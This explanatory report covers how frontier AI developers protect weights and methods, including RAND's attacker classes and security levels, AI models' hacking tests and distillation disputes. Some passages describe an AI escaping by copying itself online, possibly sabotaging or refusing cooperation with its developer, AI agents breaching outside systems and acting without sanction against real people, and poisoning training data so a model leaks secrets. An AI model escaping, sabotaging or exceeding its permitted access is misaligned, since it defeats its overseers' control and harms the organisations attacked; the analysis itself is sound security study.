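# Secrecy and intellectual-property protection for developers of frontier AI

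## What a frontier AI developer has to protect

A frontier developer is a company or group that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. These systems cost a great deal to build but can cost very little to copy, so developers rely on secrecy, computer security and law to protect them. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to prove that it invented something or that someone stole it.

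In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) asked what an inventor should do after building an AI with human-level intelligence. Announcing the system would bring the inventor credit, but it would also let every powerful organisation know that the system exists and who has it. Yampolskiy expected security agencies, the military, multinational companies, rival scientists and foreign governments to try to steal it. He also expected them to threaten the inventor's freedom and safety, either to stop further leaks or to force the inventor to help them understand the system. He valued the discovery in the trillions of dollars. An inventor could avoid the danger by using the system covertly, but would then get no credit, so Yampolskiy proposed a test that would demonstrate the system's abilities without exposing its design.

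In 2012 Yampolskiy already thought a government agency or a large corporation was the most likely builder, but he wrote for the less likely case of a lone inventor or a small team in a garage. Large companies now lead frontier development. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 from the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT. Yampolskiy's "trillions" no longer looks like an exaggeration, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at over $1 trillion.

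Nobody doubts that these companies have capable AI, because anyone can pay to try it. Yampolskiy assumed that his inventor could keep intruders away with encryption, anonymity and a secret location, but a company with thousands of employees has at most the encryption. It mostly keeps secret how its product works and how to make the next one. Yampolskiy's original question still applies to systems that a company has built but not released.

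### The assets

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, stored in a file. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are good. After that, anyone who has the file and enough computers to run it has the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

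Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Under the law firm Mishcon de Reya's definition, the developer of such a model does not provide the full training code or dataset, so a company can give away its weights and still have secrets. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and get only the answers back.

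Closed models are generally months ahead of open-weight models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January on its index of overall capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The estimate from private questions is probably fairer, since developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not.

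Whether to keep weights closed is now a political question as well as a commercial one. After Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI keep their own best models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the accusation that the company wanted to shield its business from competition and said he had never advocated a ban. In the position he published for Anthropic, he argued for caution because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years.

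Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. The fullest treatment of them as something to protect is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It groups these insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Some are used in the main training run, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or the rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Others are used after that run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the model towards more useful ones. There are also methods that make a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or improve its answers.

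Large sums are at stake. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said the cost falls about fourfold a year. Even at threefold, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about nine times the computing power for the same result.

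A thief who steals a weights file can run or adapt the model immediately without doing any research, but has only that one model, which will become outdated. A stolen insight can't be run, but the thief can use it in every model they build from then on. Someone who had obtained RLHF before its publication, to use Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example, would have had no product but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A training recipe is worth little to anyone without the computers, data and engineers to follow it, though a thief who lacks these could still sell it to someone who has them. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The RAND team therefore treats protection for insights as an addition to protection for weights.

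Training data is the text, images, code and human ratings a model learns from. The RAND team does not count a raw dataset as an insight, but does count methods of choosing, cleaning or generating data. The distinction matters because every developer can collect much the same public text, but the choice of what to filter out can noticeably change the model's quality.

A developer's source code runs its training, experiments and finished product. Much of the code's value to a thief lies in the insights that engineers have already implemented in it. At Anthropic, the company's own Claude models made 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

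### Why some insights are harder to guard

The most obvious factor in how hard a secret is to protect is its size, since an employee can memorize an idea that fits into a few sentences. The number of people who need the idea for their work also matters, because more people could be bribed or careless if every engineer uses a trick than if only three researchers know it.

An insight such as a training recipe may exist at once in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it. An intruder can copy the code or the document, and a skilled questioner can in conversation get those people to reveal what they remember. This is one reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define security levels for the whole organisation rather than prescribing separate protections for each type of insight.

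Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from the product alone. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors know that the approach works. But a subtle change to the training procedure may not be detectable from the product.

Two more properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well it works with other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable until a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, which can be weeks or years.

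For a compact example, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that many of the industry's secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people may be succeeding in stealing them. A bulky one would be a complete custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code and which nobody is going to recite over dinner. It would be convenient if the valuable secrets were the bulky ones. The RAND team saw no strong correlation. The attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer is among the most consequential ideas in the field, and it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. (Google's researchers published it in 2017, so nobody had to listen in.)

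### The trouble with selling a secret

An insight is hard to sell even when nobody is trying to steal it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, known as the disclosure paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it and don't need to pay.

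Suppose a small laboratory finds a way to halve the cost of training and offers to sell it to a larger one. The larger one will reasonably ask how it works. If the small laboratory explains, it has given the method away. If it refuses, the larger one has to guess what the method is worth. Arrow thought buyers in this position might go by the average value of such information in the past, which underprices the best ideas.

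Firm legal rights would remove the paradox, because the laboratory could show the trick and still forbid others to use it. Arrow doubted that the law could provide such rights, since it is very hard to distinguish one item of information from a similar one. He also pointed out that any productive use of information reveals some of it, that staff take it with them when they change jobs, and that a single buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. He thought this was not all bad, because information that already exists does the most good when everyone can use it for free. To the extent that an inventor succeeds in owning it, people who could have used it are kept from doing so.

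Keeping a model closed avoids part of the paradox. Customers can try the model through the API, judge its answers and pay for more without having access to the weights. But Arrow's remark about use still applies, because every answer reveals a little about the model, and a competitor who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them.

No arrangement that simple works for insights. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that buyer and seller each send an AI agent into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither of them can look into. The seller's agent explains the invention, the buyer's agent assesses it, and the two bargain. If they agree, the software releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the invention and the record of the negotiation. The agents may misjudge a price, but according to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which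 builds on the same idea, spending caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the benefit. The scheme depends on the enclave's security, and it covers only a single sale, so a buyer who has paid for the invention can still pass it on.

### Who might take it

Yampolskiy's list of enemies is still accurate. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned investors about nation-states and the hackers they sponsor, insiders with access to its systems, and people who might take a job there under a false identity, CBS News reported. It also warned that outsiders could pressure employees to hand over secrets, much as Yampolskiy feared his inventor would be coerced. Customers can also be a threat. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint considered it likely that these include other AI companies training their models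 on Claude's answers.

A stranger candidate is the AI system itself. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagined a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars on training an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has somewhere between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, but Xu and Shulman argued that this comparison understates how much of Alpha's value Alice takes with it. They compared Alice to an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has only 0.01% of the fund's money, but also knows its trading strategies and can sell them to other funds, so the share of the fund's value that leaves with the employee may be closer to 10%. Alice likewise takes valuable intellectual property with it, because it consists of the weights that Alpha paid to train.

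They then estimated what a competitor, Beta, would pay for those weights. They assumed that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. They arrived at a range of $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The lower figure is correct ($1 trillion × ½ × 10%), but on the same assumptions the upper one should be $750 billion ($3 trillion × ½ × 50%). The $1.5 trillion figure follows only if competition does not reduce profits.

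Ben Pace, a reader of the essay, objected that two sellers can undercut each other until prices reach the cost of production, so profits might fall by much more than half. Xu agreed that this cost is very low for software, but was unsure how such markets turn out in practice. Two other readers, Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo, thought wealth was the wrong measure, since a clever enough AI could steal or sabotage what it could not buy. Kokotajlo added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans.

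So the price is very uncertain, and it may not be what matters most about an escaped AI. The argument still seems sound as a point about property, because a model that escapes takes the company's most valuable file with it and needs no human accomplice. A model that also writes most of the company's code could presumably take many insights too.

### Three separate tasks

A frontier AI developer with an invention to protect has to stop others from taking it, whether they break in, hire away the staff or imitate the product. It may also have to prove to a court, a patent office or a sceptical public that it had the invention, and when. If a rival has a suspiciously similar system, the developer has to prove that the system derives from its own, and the rival will say that it did the work independently.

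Success at one of these can make the others harder. The more thoroughly a developer hides an insight, the less evidence outsiders have that it existed. A developer that accuses a rival of copying may also have to show a court what it was hiding.

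## How weights and methods are stolen, and what it takes to guard them

How much security a frontier developer needs depends on who is trying to steal from it. An intelligence service can get past precautions that would stop a hobbyist, and the stricter precautions needed to have a chance of stopping it would make many companies miserable places to do research. RAND has studied the problem for model weights and later for algorithmic insights, and both studies pair each class of attacker with a level of security.

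### Attackers and security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It divided attackers into five classes, called operational capacities, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes for insights:

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
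|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but good access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
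| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus the help of a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class of attacker has a security level with the same number. A company at level 3 can probably stop class 3 attackers and anyone weaker. The definition of level 5 is more cautious. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

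To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and looked for real cases of each. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale of 1 to 5. If an attack was feasible for class 3 but not for class 2, the defence against it generally went into level 3. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for an attacker in class 4 or 5.

The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, but a developer with valuable secrets has to withstand many operations. If 20 groups each make one independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can run class 4 operations more than 100 times a year.

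The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers and disagreed much more about states. RAND warned that its scores might be too low, because the public seldom hears about state operations and skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. It also assumed the attacker was foreign, and a developer whose own government is willing to break in or send soldiers has a much harder problem.

### Guarding a file

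Weights are easier to protect than methods. They are a file, which a company can keep on a few servers and off every laptop, as RAND expects from security level 2 upwards. Most employees, like API customers, need only the model's answers, so the company can keep them from copying the file.

The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal over a network. At 2.8 terabytes, the weights of Kimi K3 would take 32 days to pass through a connection limited to one megabyte per second, while a written description of a training trick would take a fraction of a second. But someone inside the data centre could carry the weights out on a hard drive, and a company that sells access to a model can't cut it off from the internet.

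Developers can't secure a method by locking it on a server as they can with weights, because the people who use the method have to understand it. A company might reasonably accept different levels of protection for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

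### How methods get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for the study of insights, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The team also held eight longer interviews and searched the literature for past cases of theft. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The team used their answers to calculate "gap scores", which compare the strength of the attackers with the strength of the defences at each level, and adjusted any draft level that the scores showed was too weak or too strong.

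The resulting list has 44 routes, 38 of which come from the work on weights. Five of the six new ones exist because people can see an insight or talk about it. For instance, a former employee may remember it, a stranger may coax it out of a researcher in conversation, or someone may read it off a screen. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

Most ways of stealing weights and methods are familiar from other industries. Intruders exploit software flaws, steal passwords or find carelessly configured systems. Insiders take material they already have access to. A rival or a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee with money, threats or romance, or train its own candidate and get that person hired. Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because every developer depends on other companies' chips, cloud services and chat software,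 and on open-source code written by strangers. Researchers also give away some secrets by talking too freely, for example at conference dinners.

The experts were most worried about people. They rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. Such an amateur could not plant a spy, but many of these routes need little skill because they depend on a mistake by the defender. An employee might answer a deceptive message, leave a password where others can find it, or change jobs without realising that some of what they know is a secret. AI researchers also come from a culture of discussing work openly. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers who simply looked around offices obtained sensitive information in 91% of their attempts.

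The worry seems justified, but the panel was small and its make-up may have affected the ranking. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence, but only one in supply chains and one in AI research. Background clearly mattered when the experts considered soundproof, shielded rooms. Most of those from intelligence thought the rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

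The numbers are also judgments, not based on measured rates of theft. The experts answered yes or no for each attack, and the team combined their answers into a five-point score, so a high score may reflect how many experts thought an attack possible more than how easy it is. Readers can't check this, because the appendix meant to contain the full scores is about something else. The team also did not estimate what the theft of any particular insight would cost its owner. A company can use the levels to see what it would probably need against a given attacker, but it has to decide for itself whether the expense is worthwhile.

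### The five levels for insights

Level 1 adds little to what a company should already do for its weights. At this level, the company keeps experimental models off the public internet, monitors important devices for signs of intrusion and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights.

At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The company encrypts every device that holds insights, manages employees' phones centrally, trains staff to recognise approaches from spies and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. It also gives employees a safe way to report security problems. Nearly all of this is ordinary good practice, and researchers would hardly notice most of it.

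Staff would notice the restrictions at level 3. The company formally classifies its secrets and uses software to control who may see them. Researchers may no longer use their own laptops or plug in USB drives. New recruits are screened, software monitors employees for unusual behaviour, and inspectors make random checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare these measures to those that security-conscious defence contractors already take, so a commercial company can manage them.

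At Level 4, employees have to report certain relationships, accept limits on foreign travel and submit publications for review (which also reduces what outsiders can learn about the company). Remote employees must work from an approved address. The most sensitive work takes place on networks with no outside connection, in rooms that block radio signals and sound, and some files open only when two authorised people are present. The company may also plant false information, giving each recipient a different version, to find out who is leaking.

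At level 5, all work on the most sensitive insights takes place in isolated, physically hardened buildings. Only people with clearance from a single country may see those insights, which would exclude many researchers in a field that recruits worldwide. Staff may have to live on site. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a critical system has failed and the people who could repair it are in another building.

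A private company may not be able to do all this alone. It has no power to run a national clearance system, and it may need government help to vet staff, get a shielded building accredited or verify that nobody tampered with its hardware on the way from the factory. Because these things can take years, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any developer that might one day want level 5 to approach the national security agencies early. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't solve the problem alone, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

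### One recipe in three forms

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr Chen, on another team, has to decide which data to collect next, so she wants to know how the reduction depends on the data.

The recipe is stored as code. At level 1, any employee who can log in can read it, so a thief needs only one employee's password. At level 2, only the training team and a few others with a clear need can read it. At level 3, the files carry labels that stop the computer from copying them to unapproved places. At level 4, each team's files have separate encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server on Dr Chen's team still can't read the recipe. By level 5, no network connects Dr Chen's team to the training team.

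The technique is also written down in a document. In a company with no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole document into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it to her laptop. From level 2 onwards, she instead gets a summary that answers her question and leaves out the technique. At level 3, a member of the training team prepares the summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve it, and her copy contains a hidden mark that identifies her if it turns up at a competitor.

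Finally, the recipe is probably hardest to protect, at any level, in the memories of the people who developed it, where none of this technology works. The company can train them to recognise a suspiciously curious stranger, bind them with confidentiality agreements and remind them of their duties when they leave. It can also limit how many people know the whole recipe. At level 5 Dr Chen doesn't know who works on it, so nobody can trick or bribe her into identifying them. But a company can't take back what a departing employee remembers, and a confidentiality agreement only lets it take legal action after a leak.

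### The price of compartmentalisation

Dividing secrets in this way is called compartmentalisation. The experts strongly agreed that it was the foundation of security for insights, because it limits what a thief gains from any single success. A spy who gets a job on Dr Chen's team learns only what that team knows, and someone who wants everything has to break into or recruit from each compartment.

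It also makes research slower. Dr Chen could once have had her answer in minutes by sending a message. At level 5, her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to understand it, two researchers write a summary, and a security officer reviews it. The answer then reaches her on a storage device handed over at an agreed place. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say is particularly difficult at level 5, where nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the top compartments. Teams that can't see each other's work may also repeat each other's failed experiments, and knowing what doesn't work is part of what makes an insight valuable.

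An AI assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets in a suggestion to another. Restricting the assistant to one compartment at a time makes it less useful. For a developer whose models write most of its code, this could be a bigger sacrifice than following the travel rules. Level 4 forbids coding assistants that run on outside servers, although a frontier developer could presumably run its own.

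The experts disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense of strong security, but none denied that security was needed or that it was expensive. The answer depends partly on how long an insight stays valuable. Spending years building a shielded facility would make little sense for an insight that competitors will discover next month, though the facility could also protect the company's later discoveries.

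### Where developers stand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many developers of proprietary AI already meet levels 1 and 2, or should want to, though they based this on impression rather than an audit.

Developers have their own security scales. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying its "AI Safety Level 3" security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to protect weights from most attackers, including organised criminals, but not from sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Despite the similar name, RAND's level 3 does cover insiders. Neither level guarantees protection against a determined state.

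RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta model appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral did in early 2024. Large technology companies with good security have also lost control of source code. Hackers who broke into Google around 2010 were able to alter its code, and Microsoft later confirmed that the group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code. At the end of 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models, and took data from the computers of people who installed it. In the most prominent insider case, US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking AI trade secrets.

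In 2026 the intruders included AI models. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and reached the company's production database. In a separate incident, four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests.

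This list is incomplete. A company may not know that someone has copied its files, and if it does, it has reasons to keep quiet. None of these examples involves a spy agency stealing a frontier model's weights, but RAND's experts would not have expected to hear of such a theft.

### AI models as burglars

The classes in RAND's scheme rest on the assumption that skill is scarce. An attacker with $1,000 and a few days is weak because those resources don't provide much expertise. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes an April 2026 letter to business leaders from the British minister Liz Kendall. She wrote that the most serious attacks had relied for years on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that AI models could now do work that used to require rare expertise.

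The evidence then was a test called The Last Ones, which requires a model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders gave it strong protections and left no deliberate way in. They expected every model released in 2026 to fail, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

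On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened cyber range, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The task was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the range's research department, which is close to what a thief of AI methods would want. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That cost is well within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker.

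It does not follow that an amateur can now rob a frontier developer. Help Net Security lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real burglary:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no human or AI defenders were watching and responding.
- One important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords.
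- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

The simulated network's lack of defenders matters most here, because a developer at level 3 or above would watch its network closely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests with real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "elite" category.

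Safeguards offer less reassurance, because they protect only against people who use the model through its owner. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without them, so a stolen model that is good at hacking can be used to steal other secrets. Attackers can also avoid the owner's safeguards by using open-weight models. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the latest jumps in ability. Abilities like those shown in the Zero Energy test may reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

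All this makes RAND's estimates for weaker attackers look out of date. The expert workshop on insights took place in May 2025, and the scores for weights are older. RAND said at the time that they described current feasibility and could change substantially. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have grown about sixteenfold between the workshop and the December announcement. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports.

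The five classes can still be used, since they are defined by attackers' resources, but an attacker in class 1 or 2 can probably do more with those resources than before. A developer that chose level 2 because it was worried only about opportunists may now need some level 3 protections, such as dividing its network into separate zones and checking every piece of outside code.

The change affects some routes more than others. The Zero Energy test was about breaking into computers, so it bears on the recipe as code and as a document, and hardly at all on what its inventors might reveal in conversation. Defenders can use the same models. Two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro. The difficulty is fixing weaknesses quickly enough, and the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to deal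 with them within hours instead of days.

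## Copying a model by training on its outputs

Distillation is training one model to imitate another by using the other's answers. The imitator is usually called the student and the original the teacher. Securing the teacher's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because it requires only the answers, which the developer sells.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company has a decent language model, the student, and wants to make it better at fixing faulty software by training it on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The company first gathers tens of thousands of programming problems to use as prompts. It chooses them carefully because the student will mostly improve at whatever they cover. It can write the problems itself, generate them with the teacher, or reuse questions from its own customers.

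The company then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. If the teacher shows its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers), the company saves that too. The reasoning is often more useful than the answer because the student can learn from it how to reach the answer. The company throws out duplicates and mistakes, perhaps by running the code to see if it works or by asking the teacher to check it.

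Next, the company trains the student to imitate what is left. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y₁ … yₙ*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher generated. *L* is zero if the student assigns a probability of 1 to every such token, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

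In the original version of distillation, a student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities for all possible tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 95% to "Canberra" and 4% to "Sydney", and a student trained on both numbers also learns that "Sydney" is the most plausible mistake. A customer using an API usually gets only the word "Canberra". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that people now use "distillation" for training on either the probabilities or the text alone, and also for using a strong model as a judge.

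When the teacher acts as a judge, the student attempts each problem many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, points out that some tasks need a very capable judge. Almost any model can check a sum, but few can tell whether someone has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking it.

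Finally, the company tests the student on problems it hasn't trained on. Where the student is still weak, the company collects more answers and repeats the process.

### What the student gets

The student gets none of the teacher's weights, code or original training data, and its developer doesn't learn how the teacher was built. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, and the computers and engineers to train it.

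The student learns behaviour, and some kinds of behaviour are easier to copy than others. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked their answers, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style far more than its knowledge, and they improved little or not at all on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Copying a model's reasoning may carry over more widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model can help a student towards dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either.

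Safeguards are less likely to transfer to the student model. Training on thousands of helpful programming answers gives it few examples of refusals, so its developer would have to add safeguards separately.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Frontier developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools to do the same. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. Competitors also distil each other's models. Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

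Adversarial distillation is distilling a model against its owner's will, usually through disguised accounts. CNAS's definition also requires the copier to be working for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction. Under that definition, xAI could not have committed adversarial distillation against OpenAI, even if OpenAI objected.

### The accusations of 2026

Three American developers described such campaigns in February 2026. In a February 12 letter to a committee of the House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had disguised their access by using third-party routers,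 according to passages of the letter in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the three had gone through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

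Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

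By September the numbers were much larger, and Anthropic had added four companies to the list:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
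| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

The methods had also changed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model but received Claude's answers, and their requests both supplied prompts and helped disguise the copying. Some requests also contained secrets. One customer, whom Anthropic thought likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a person, believing the model was Moonshot's Kimi. SenseTime bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company.

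These are one company's counts, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that favours a strong response, labels Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The US government has since backed the general charge. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and the agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

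Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). After American officials threatened sanctions in July, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models are released at nearly the same time as the American ones they supposedly copy, that some are ahead in certain skills, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* observes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling distillation widespread in both countries.

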